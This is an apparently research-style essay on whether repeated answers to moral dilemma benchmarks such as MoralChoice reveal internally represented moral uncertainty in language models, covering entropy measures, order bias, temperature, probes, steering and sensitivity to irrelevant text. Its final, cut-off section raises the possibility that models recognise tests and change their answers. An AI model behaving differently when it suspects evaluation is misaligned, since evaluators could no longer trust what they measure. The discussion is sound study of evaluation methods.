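# Whether behavioral moral benchmarks reveal internally represented moral uncertainty

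## What it would mean for a model to represent moral uncertainty

A moral benchmark is a set of moral questions, usually short dilemmas, that researchers ask a language model in order to score its answers. Many benchmarks use a forced choice, in which the prompt describes a situation and requires the model to pick one of two acts. When researchers repeat the question, the picks often vary. The answer distribution is how often the model gives each answer. A model is morally uncertain if it is unsure which act is right, which is a fact about its internal state. A split answer distribution can come about in several ways, so it does not by itself show that the model is morally uncertain.

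A dying man makes his sister promise never to tell his adult daughter that he was not her biological father. Years later, the daughter asks her aunt directly whether he was. The aunt can keep the promise or tell the truth. Suppose we ask three language models 100 times each what the aunt should do, and each model answers "tell her" 60 times and "keep the promise" 40 times.

The credence model has an internal quantity that works like a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, between 0 and 1. Its value is 0.6 for the claim that the aunt ought to tell, and the model answers "tell her" 60% of the time. The order model has no such quantity. It picks whichever option the prompt lists first, and when the tester shuffled the options, "tell her" happened to come first in 60 of the 100 prompts. Real models show milder versions of this order bias. The imitating model predicts what people would write.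 In the text it learned from, about 60% of the people arguing over family secrets favoured telling, and it reproduces that split.

All three models get the same score, but small changes to the test would separate them. If the tester reverses the options in every prompt, the order model's 60/40 becomes 40/60 and the other two don't change. If the tester adds that a large new poll found 80% of people in favour of keeping the promise, the imitating model should shift towards keeping it. The credence model might shift a little, since other people's opinions are some evidence, but there is no particular reason to expect it to reach 80%.

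### Uncertainty about what

Philosophers use "moral uncertainty" fairly strictly, to mean being unsure which act is right, or which moral view is correct, when the facts are not in doubt. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The book represents moral uncertainty as credences spread over rival moral theories, and it allows for credences that have no precise value.

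Factual uncertainty is different from moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens its discussion with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She has no moral doubt, and given what she knows, she ought to prescribe A. A model could split its answers on the aunt's dilemma for a similar reason, such as the prompt not saying how the daughter would take the news. When a dilemma leaves consequences vague, it mixes moral and factual doubt, and we cannot separate them using the answer distribution.

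Several other things produce split answers, or go along with them, without being moral uncertainty:

- Moral ambiguity is a property of the scenario: competent people disagree about it, or it leaves out details that matter. A model can have a settled position on an ambiguous scenario, as many people do.
- Disagreement among people is a fact about a population. If 60% of a country is sure the aunt should tell and 40% is sure she shouldn't, the country is divided and nobody in it is unsure.
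- Indecision between equally good options is compatible with complete moral confidence. Someone may be certain that the aunt may do either, and then toss a coin because the form demands an answer. MacAskill and colleagues allow for several options being equally fit to choose, and for moral views on which some options cannot be ranked against each other at all.
- Random sampling is part of how language models generate text, and it makes answers vary whatever the model encodes about the dilemma.

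Having credence in an answer is also different from choosing it, which makes even the credence model odder than it looks. Philosophers disagree about how a morally uncertain person should act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main proposals. Under one of them, "My Favorite Theory", people should follow only the moral theory they have most credence in. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours telling would then say "tell her" 100 times out of 100. A rival proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for it under each theory, weighted by credence in that theory and added up. Except in ties, this also gives the same answer every time, but it can be the answer the person has less credence in. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has 49% credence that the members of some animal species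 have moral standing, and could do something that benefits a human very slightly while harming those animals massively. Going ahead seems reckless, even though the view the person thinks more likely permits it.

So a 60/40 split in a model's answers expresses a credence of 0.6 only if the model matches its answer rate to its credence, which neither of these theories recommends. A model that gives the same answer every time may still encode a good deal of doubt, which matters just as much for benchmarks.

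### How a model produces an answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the mechanics in plain terms. A language model breaks its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each one into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a long series of layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the result. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. From the activations at the last layer, for the last token, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into token probabilities, the probability of each possible next token:

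$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can often set. If we ignore all other tokens, the formula for a forced choice between "1" and "2" reduces to $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T})$, so $p_1$ depends only on the temperature and the gap between the two logits.

Researchers often condense a split into its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ it is

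$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. An 80/20 split has 0.72 bits and a 99/1 split has 0.08 bits. Entropy changes little near an even split, so the 60/40 split of the three imagined models still has 0.97 bits.

Now take a model whose logit for "1" is exactly 1 higher than its logit for "2", and change nothing but the temperature:

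| Temperature | Probability of "1" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 62% | 0.96 bits |

The activations and logits are identical in all three rows. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves in general that entropy rises with temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always produces its top-scoring token, and as it grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely. A tester who samples 100 answers at a low temperature can therefore get nearly unanimous answers from a model whose answers would have been split at a higher temperature.

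Reading token probabilities directly avoids part of this problem. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that widely used software such as the OpenAI API typically returns probabilities computed from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever the sampling temperature. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) calls the distribution at temperature 1 the model's original learned distribution. That makes it a sensible convention for comparing models, but it doesn't make 73% a degree of moral belief. Outsiders also can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter (2026), a service that offers many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports and ignores if a user supplies them.

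What the learned distribution represents depends on the training. In pre-training, developers show the model the start of a passage and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Its 60/40 split on the aunt's dilemma is, on the face of it, a forecast of how the text continues, so base models are close to the imitating model by construction. Developers usually then train the model to follow requests and behave as an assistant, producing an instruction-tuned model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes this as changing the model's probability distributions so that outputs align more with desirable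 answers. After tuning, the gap between two logits therefore partly reflects what raters liked.

A system trained to predict text, or to please raters, might still encode something about right and wrong, because its training objective does not settle how it meets that objective. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about truth. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped.

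A model can also fail a test even though it has the capacity being tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how the capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to base models, using tests of whether a model can follow another person's false belief as an example. A base model that cannot reply in the required format may still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. Likewise, if a base model rambles when asked to answer "1" or "2", its response is not evidence about whether it distinguishes hard dilemmas from easy ones.

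### Probes and steering

One basic tool for studying a model's activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from them. For example, to look for information about truth, a researcher runs many true and false sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups along a single direction. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

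An internal signal can go with a property without representing it. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the test sets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not reliably on the negated ones.

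The obvious labels for training a probe for moral uncertainty, "ambiguous" and "clear-cut", describe scenarios. A probe that recovers them shows that the model encodes moral ambiguity or something that accompanies it in the dataset, such as longer descriptions or the vocabulary of medical ethics. It doesn't show that the model is itself unsure. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is appropriately cautious about what its probes show. They found information about whether a sentence is coherent, which grew stronger with depth and became especially predictive of the model's own decision in layers 17 and 18. Length and vocabulary did not explain the result. The paper still does not claim that the model represents impossibility. According to the paper, that claim would require generalisation to new rule systems, robustness across models,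 and evidence that the structure plays a causal part in the model's judgments.

Steering provides causal evidence. A researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which the model classifies statements such as "Paris is in France" as true or false. The researchers swap the activations that seem to encode truth for ones that seem to encode falsity, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" before and after. If the model's performance gets systematically worse, it was using those activations for the task.

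### Four criteria for a belief, applied to moral doubt

One way to measure people's credences from their behavior is to pay them for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier rule, a person who announces a credence $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim turns out true and $1-x^2$ if it turns out false. The expected payment is highest when people announce their real credence, so someone whose real credence is 0.6 does best by announcing exactly $x = 0.6$. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive money and may not care about it. For moral claims it would fail with people too, because nobody can determine which payment is due.

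Their alternative is to look inside. They propose four criteria that an internal representation should satisfy, each to a greater or lesser degree, before it is useful to call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote them with factual beliefs in mind. (Whether it makes sense to attribute credences to language models at all is a separate philosophical dispute.)

**Accuracy** requires that the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For credences, that means scoring well under a rule like Brier's. Because the test needs claims whose truth is settled, Herrmann and Levinstein exclude much of philosophy, giving "humans have free will" as an example of an unusable sentence. A credence of 0.6 that the aunt ought to tell can't be scored for the same reason. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability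 Through Argumentation Analysis*, argue more generally that morally charged decisions have no answer key. Most benchmarks are still scored as if one existed. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most compare answers with a "ground truth", despite philosophical arguments that moral differences among reasonable people rule out a definitive one.

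*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) meets the same obstacle when it applies the four criteria to emotion, and concludes that accuracy has "no direct analogue" there, since there is no fact that an emotion representation is correct about. Accuracy may be easier to test in the moral case. Almost everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so researchers can at least check that a candidate representation shows little doubt about that. They might also include claims the model could not reasonably be sure of, as Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in passing, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A good representation should sit near the middle on those. But the natural way to choose moral equivalents is to ask where people disagree, so a representation that passes may be tracking public disagreement, which is what the imitating model does.

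**Coherence** can be tested without knowing the correct moral answers. The representation should roughly obey the rules of probability and stay the same when the question is reworded. If the credence that the aunt ought to tell is 0.6, the credence that it is not the case that she ought to tell should be 0.4. Neither should change when the options are swapped, which rules out the order model.

Forced choice makes this criterion harder to check because "she ought to tell" and "she ought to keep the promise" are both false if either act is permissible. Suppose a model has credence 0.3 that the aunt ought to tell, 0.1 that she ought to keep the promise, and 0.6 that she may do either. If it splits the permissible cases evenly, it will say "tell her" 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.3). The answers again split 60/40, but the model's credence that telling is required is half of what that split suggests.

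*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested representations of factual claims and found little exact coherence, though modest adjustments would generally have made the measured probabilities coherent. Those were controlled factual domains, and moral claims may well behave worse. Even perfect coherence would not show that a representation is a belief, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, many other things are coherent too, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. The shares of a population that hold each of several mutually exclusive views add up to 1, just as credences do, so the imitating model can pass a coherence test.

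**Uniformity** requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across subject matter. A direction in the activations that tracks doubt about broken promises should also track doubt about triage and about eating animals. Results on factual statements are not encouraging, since Marks and Tegmark found different directions for truth even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement and expect better tools to loosen what it demands in practice. A representation of moral uncertainty should also be specific to moral questions. If the direction responds just as strongly to a hard question about chemistry, it encodes doubt in general, and a researcher who tested only moral dilemmas would not notice.

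**Use** requires that the model draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it computes its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model asked what to take out in the rain. If researchers steer it towards treating "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. The researchers know beforehand that this answer is worse. Nobody knows which answer is worse in the aunt case, so researchers who steer a representation of moral uncertainty have to look for the effects of doubt rather than a drop in performance. These effects are token probabilities closer to 50/50, more hedging (wording that softens or withholds a verdict), lower stated confidence (the confidence a model reports in words or as a number), and perhaps a question about missing details. Which of them to expect depends on how the rest of the model uses the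 information, which Herrmann and Levinstein concede is mostly opaque. A null result on one of them is therefore weaker evidence against use than it would be in the umbrella case.

### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 *Nature* paper on evaluating the moral competence of language models, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The facsimile problem makes it hard to infer competence from performance. As Henselmans and colleagues summarise it, nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral output resembles the moral reasoning the output appears to reflect. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the problem as imitating the surface form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments.

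Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that it would be wrong to infer moral expertise from "plausible-sounding advice". According to the site's account of the paper, models have in effect memorised the moral test questions that experts have written, along with the commentary on them. In one case the *Nature* paper cites, models also gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open-ended reply.

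Later work has found evidence on both sides. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that the 13 models it examined overwhelmingly use the moral language of the highest stages of human moral development, regardless of size or prompting, and that some give justifications that don't match the actions they choose. On 200 highly ambiguous dilemmas, Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning before a verdict with the justification after it, and the type of argument differed in at least 20% of cases for every model they could compare. By contrast, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when frontier models write marking schemes for moral analyses, the schemes capture 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones. This is hard to dismiss as empty rhetoric, but it is evidence that models notice considerations, and a model could list every consideration in the aunt's dilemma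 without encoding any degree of doubt about how they balance.

The facsimile problem extends to moral uncertainty because doubt is easy to imitate. Human writing about hard dilemmas is full of phrases like "it depends" and "there are good arguments on both sides", and a model can reproduce them as readily as it reproduces a verdict. Variation across a model's answers can imitate doubt more subtly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists, among the challenges Haas and colleagues raise, that models can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have one stable standpoint. Asked about the aunt's dilemma 100 times, a model might confidently defend honesty in 60 answers and promise-keeping in 40. This would look like credence divided between two moral theories, even though none of the answers involved any doubt.

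Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that pose unfamiliar questions and vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. In the aunt example, a real credence should shift if the daughter needs her family's medical history for a diagnosis, but not if she asks on a Tuesday. The order model would fail this test. The imitating model might well pass it, because the public it imitates would also change its mind if the daughter needed the history for a diagnosis, and would ignore the day of the week.

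## The MoralChoice survey: how far repeated answers reveal uncertainty

The practice of asking a language model the same dilemma many times, and treating a split in its answers as uncertainty, goes back to *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). This survey presented a dataset of 1,367 short scenarios, called MoralChoice, to 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Other researchers have since repeated the survey on newer models, used its measures for other purposes, and reused its scenarios with linear probes.

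Scherrer and colleagues knew that the order and wording of options affect models' answers, and much of their method is designed to separate these effects from indecision about the dilemma itself. The method does this fairly well, but it is much less clear whether the remaining indecision is moral uncertainty.

### Which scenarios count as ambiguous

Each scenario briefly describes a situation and offers two acts. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one act is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither act should be clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the respondent can assist or refuse. The researchers worked from ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", "do not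 deceive" and "do your duty".

The researchers checked the easy scenarios more strictly than the hard ones. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidates for the easy set, three paid annotators judged whether one act was clearly preferable in each, and the researchers dropped the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous. For the hard set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model generate 2,000 more in the same style, and reviewed the results themselves. Annotators labelled which rules each act in the hard set broke, but the researchers didn't ask them whether the choice was difficult. "High ambiguity" is therefore the researchers' own judgement, and the survey has no data on how much people disagree about these scenarios.

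Some scenarios in the hard set don't look hard. In one published example, a friend offers to help with a student's final paper for a price, and the student can pay for the paper or do the work alone. The annotators' labels also suggest this. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found that annotators agreed that exactly one of the two acts broke a moral rule in 544 of the 680 scenarios, and that both did in only 29. A choice can still be hard when only one option breaks a rule, as with the dying mother, but a model that follows rules could answer most of the hard set without uncertainty.

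### Turning answers into entropy

The researchers asked about each scenario in six question forms. They used three templates:

- A/B labels the acts A and B and asks for a letter.
- Repeat asks the model to copy out the act it would choose.
- Compare asks whether the model prefers one act over the other, yes or no.

Each template appears with the two acts in both orders. For each combination of template and order, the survey sampled 10 answers at temperature 1 for the hard scenarios and 5 for the easy ones. This makes 60 answers per hard scenario and 30 per easy one, each from a fresh conversation. A text-matching program then assigned every answer to one of the two acts.

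The **action likelihood** is the probability that a model's answer to one question form favours a given act, summed over all the token sequences that express that choice. Because several companies did not release token probabilities, the researchers estimated it as the share of sampled answers that favoured the act. Averaging over the six forms with equal weights gives the marginal action likelihood, and the entropy of that average is the **marginal action entropy**. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are the analyst's choice, since it is hard to say how a typical user would phrase the question, and that other weights could lead to different conclusions.

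Marginal entropy mixes two kinds of variation, and the survey has a measure for each. **Average entropy per form (QF-E)** is the entropy of the answers to each form, averaged over the forms. **Question-form consistency (QF-C)** is 1 minus the average distance between each form's answer distribution and the overall one. Write $p_z$ for the action likelihood on form $z$, $\bar p$ for the average over the six forms, and $D$ for the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits). Then

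$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} H(p_z)}_{\text{QF-E}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} D(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)}_{1-\text{QF-C}}$$

So the marginal entropy is exactly the variation within forms plus the variation between them.

In the aunt's dilemma, an evenly split model answers "tell her" half the time on every form. The order model always gives the same answer to a given form, but its answer flips when the order of the options changes. A third model leans towards the first option without always choosing it.

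| Model | "Tell her" when listed first | "Tell her" when listed second | Marginal entropy | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Order model | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Leans towards the first option | 80% | 20% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.72 |

All three have the maximum marginal entropy, and only QF-E and QF-C distinguish them. A benchmark that reported marginal entropy alone would rate the order model as maximally uncertain.

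*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a later plain-language account, uses "certain" to mean that a model reliably picks the same act, regardless of how confident it sounds. Shi and Scherrer read high certainty with high consistency as a fixed opinion, and low certainty with high consistency as no strong opinion. They consider certain but inconsistent answers hard to interpret, because the model may be responding to something other than the meaning of the question. They also report that no model was both uncertain and inconsistent, but their cut-offs make that combination impossible. A model counted as uncertain if its QF-E was above 0.7 bits and as inconsistent if its QF-C was below 0.6, so a model that was both would need a marginal entropy above 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 bits, and the maximum for two options is 1 bit.

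The decomposition identifies the order model, but it cannot distinguish the credence model from the imitating model. Both answer "tell her" 60% of the time on every form, so both have a QF-E of 0.97 bits and a QF-C of 1. A model that is certain that both acts are permissible and picks at random gets similar scores. A model with a credence of 0.6 that always chooses the likelier option gets a QF-E of zero. QF-E, like any entropy of sampled answers, also rises with temperature.

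The variation that the decomposition sets aside may also carry some information. Suppose that listing "tell her" first raises its logit by 3 relative to the other option, and listing it second lowers it by 3. If the options are otherwise tied, the model says "tell her" 95% of the time when that option comes first and 5% when it comes second. If the content of the dilemma already favours telling by 6, the model says "tell her" at least 95% of the time in either order. The same bias flips the model's usual answer only when the options are close, so a flip is some evidence that they were. Close logits are still not moral doubt, but QF-C counts this closeness as inconsistency.

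### What the 28 models answered

On the easy scenarios, most models put a high probability on the commonsense act. The exceptions often involved games. In one scenario, a basketball player could fake a foul to win a free throw, and 11 of the 28 models chose to fake it. Shi and Scherrer speculate that the training data often shows people committing minor deceptions like this. The questions make such answers more likely, because two of the three templates ask "which of the following would you do?" and none asks which act is right. A model that predicts what a typical player would do gives a reasonable answer to the question as posed.

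Six small models appeared uncertain even on the easy scenarios. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, usually gave the same answer when a question was repeated in the same form, but their answers changed with the template or the order of the options. Their marginal entropy therefore came mostly from how the questions were presented. The other three, a small Google model and two from the BigScience project, gave a similar mix of answers across forms, but their answers varied when the same form was repeated.

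This last result suggests that high QF-E need not reflect moral uncertainty. It is implausible that a model had moral doubts about running over a pedestrian, and a very small model that can't follow the question well will also give split answers on every form of it. High QF-E on a hard scenario is therefore informative only if the same model has low QF-E on easy ones. Many models in the survey passed this check, because their answers were much more divided on the hard scenarios. The difference they responded to could be moral ambiguity, but the hard scenarios also have descriptions more than twice as long on average, and a different model wrote most of them.

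On the hard scenarios, most models gave split answers, but seven had clear preferences in most cases: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1, Google's PaLM 2 and Google's Flan-T5-XL. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which Scherrer and colleagues translate as a split of roughly 80/20. (An average of 0.7 would also fit a model that was unanimous on 30% of the scenarios and evenly split on the rest.)

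GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models also agreed with one another. Across scenarios, the action likelihoods of any two of them had a correlation of at least 0.75. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a cluster of the open models and two from the company AI21. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the dying mother end her life, continuing a revolution that would get some people killed, and using deadly force to stop a prison revolt. But GPT-4 strongly disagreed with the other three about whether a software developer should write an algorithm that would put people out of work.

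Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced these leanings. This seems likely, since models from rival companies converged and most of them had such training. But Flan-T5-XL was decisive without it, Google had not disclosed how it tuned PaLM 2, and the survey did not compare the same model before and after preference training. If the hypothesis is right, decisive answers are weaker evidence that a model has no doubt. Raters may prefer clear, consistent answers, and training on their ratings would then widen the gap between two logits whether or not it changed any internal representation of how closely balanced the considerations are.

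### Refusals, missing answers and small samples

Some models declined to answer when first asked, so the researchers added instructions. In the A/B version, they told the model that its vocabulary was limited to A or B and that it could not begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". This removed the most natural ways of expressing doubt, along with answers such as "either would be fine" and "it depends on her prognosis". But refusals are also poor evidence of doubt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 still refused relatively often on the hard scenarios, and their refusals may reflect company policy. Some of the smallest models also refused often, usually with a bare "I cannot ...", which may just repeat words from the instruction.

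The scoring of missing answers can produce odd results. The researchers left out any answer that matched neither act, and if a model gave no valid answer at all to a form, they set its action likelihood for that form to 0.5. A model that declines nine times and says "tell her" once therefore counts as completely certain on that form. If it declines the tenth time as well, it counts as completely uncertain. Now suppose that a model says "tell her" every time on the A/B and Repeat forms and declines every time on both Compare forms. Its marginal likelihood for telling is

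$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

as if it had chosen to keep the promise one time in six, when it never did. Invalid answers were only about 1% of the total for most models, so the rule probably had little effect on the main results. It matters more for the models that refused often, and it would matter a great deal in a survey that allowed refusals.

Ten answers per form is also a small sample. If a model's true probability of saying "tell her" is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10} \approx 0.16$, and the model will produce an 8–2 split or a more lopsided one about 11% of the time. For easy scenarios, the researchers took only five answers per form, which raises the standard error to 0.22. Pooling all 60 answers to a hard scenario lowers it to about 0.06 if the forms agree. Sampling error makes comparisons between single scenarios unreliable,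 particularly on one form, but random errors largely cancel in an average over 680 scenarios.

Small samples are, on average, more lopsided than the distribution they come from, so entropy estimated from them is too low. For an evenly split model, the estimate averages 0.92 bits with ten answers and 0.83 with five. The marginal entropy uses six times as many answers and is underestimated much less than QF-E, so the two errors do not cancel. The difference, about 0.06 bits for an evenly split model on a hard scenario, makes the model look less consistent across question forms than it is. This bias is too small to explain the survey's main findings, but it matters when judging whether a particular dilemma leaves a model at 0.9 bits or at 1.

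### Newer models on the same scenarios

The 2023 results describe models that are now very old. Sauter and Schirmer reran the survey in 2026 on 22 newer instruction-tuned models, with the same six forms, 60 samples per scenario and a temperature of 1. They turned off the reasoning that newer models can do before answering, and report only marginal differences when they left it on. For 19 of the 22 models, the median likelihood of choosing the rule-breaking act was below 0.5, and for most companies it was lower in newer releases, often below 0.25. They describe current models as decisive and rule-adherent, in contrast with the uncertainty that Scherrer and colleagues reported.

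The trend towards rule-following looks real, since it appears between older and newer models in the same rerun. The contrast with 2023 is less secure. Sauter and Schirmer kept only 302 of the 680 hard scenarios, all of them cases where annotators agreed that exactly one act broke the rule, and these are the easiest for a rule-follower to decide. "Decisive" is also relative, since a likelihood of 0.25 still has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Sauter and Schirmer chose MoralChoice partly because its dilemmas were novel and models were less likely to have memorised answers, but it has been public since 2023, and the training data of a 2025 model may well include the scenarios and the paper about them.

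A smaller study using the same measure found similar results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applied marginal action entropy to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, with six queries per scenario. All four were generally consistent, with o3 the most variable. The paper prompted the models to take a clear stance and avoid a neutral one. It interprets entropy as a measure of consistency under repetition, which is a more modest and safer interpretation than uncertainty.

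Sauter and Schirmer's main experiment added a morally relevant detail to the dilemmas that favoured breaking the rule: an explicit statement of the good it would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a closer relationship, so that hostages became members of the respondent's family. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the average shifts were similar (8 to 12 points), though people responded most strongly to relationships and most models to explicit benefits.

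A model with a settled moral view should give some weight to details like these, so the shifts are not a fault in themselves. But a model's starting point made no clear difference to the size of the shift, and models that usually followed the rule moved about as far as models with even splits. We would expect lopsided answers to be harder to move if they expressed firm conviction. Sauter and Schirmer also found directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that enlarged or cancelled these shifts when added or subtracted. This is causal evidence about how context affects the model's answers, but they did not look for a representation of doubt.

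### Irrelevant text

Morally irrelevant details are a harder test, because they shouldn't move a credence at all. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories, each followed by the word "Later", in front of MoralChoice scenarios. They took ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories from a psychological database that rates texts for emotional tone. In a pleasant story, someone makes breakfast and reads the newspaper; in a neutral one, someone untangles their hair after a party; in an unpleasant one, a foul-smelling drunk grabs someone's sleeve outside a train station. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could plausibly excuse someone from a duty.

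They tested GPT-4.1 and three much smaller open models on the A/B form in both orders, and calculated each act's probability from the logits, so the results have no sampling error. The table shows the average absolute change, in percentage points, from the same scenario without a story. Each range covers the three kinds of story.

| Model | Hard scenarios | Easy scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2–11.4 | 0.2–1.4 |
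| Gemma 3 4B | 14.6–16.3 | 1.5–3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.2–16.4 | 21.8–30.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.2–20.9 | 1.8–5.1 |

On the hard scenarios, irrelevant text shifted the models' choice probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average. Emotional tone mattered little, since a neutral story about hair had nearly as much effect as the one about the drunk at the station. The shifts went in both directions, so they largely canceled out in the average. GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the act listed as Action 1 in the dataset moved by at least 10 points on the typical scenario, but its average over all hard scenarios stayed within 2 points of the original 68%. Reporting only the average would hide nearly all of this change. Entropy can also hide it, because if a story turns a 60/40 split into 40/60, the preferred act changes but the entropy stays at 0.97 bits.

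The table may show that these models are unsure about hard dilemmas, and that unsure respondents are easily swayed. Three of the four were much steadier on easy scenarios. Human moral judgement may be similar. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around pleasant smells and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But arithmetic predicts much of the pattern even if the models have no doubt. Changing the gap between two logits by 0.5 can raise a 50% probability to 62%, while the same change in the opposite direction lowers a 99% probability only to 98.4%. Any system that computes probabilities from logits is easier to sway when the options are close, whatever the reason they are close.

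Either way, the result weakens the case for treating any particular split of answers as a credence. If a model answers "tell her" 60% of the time, but 75% after a story about breakfast, there is no obvious reason to prefer one number to the other. Researchers could treat each story as another question form and average over the stories, which would move this variation out of QF-E and into QF-C. But there is no natural list of stories, so the marginal likelihood would depend on which ones they picked.

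Attempts to remove the effect mostly failed. On the easy scenarios, telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3 4B reason first did not substantially help either. In one reasoning trace, it predicted what the user was likely to do based on the possibility that an earlier experience with a messy roommate had left them in a bad mood. The imitating model would reason this way, since a morally irrelevant story can still help predict what someone will do.

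The main limits of the study are its choice of models and its notion of irrelevance, which the researchers concede is subjective. GPT-4.1 was generally the least affected of the four, and stronger models may be steadier still. Even so, a shift of 10 points on the typical hard scenario is as large as many of the shifts that Sauter and Schirmer got from details that do matter morally. (The figures are not strictly comparable, because theirs are net movements in one direction.)

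### Models that suspect a test

Researchers who survey people have to allow for respondents who say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Language models raise a similar problem only if recognising a test changes their answers.

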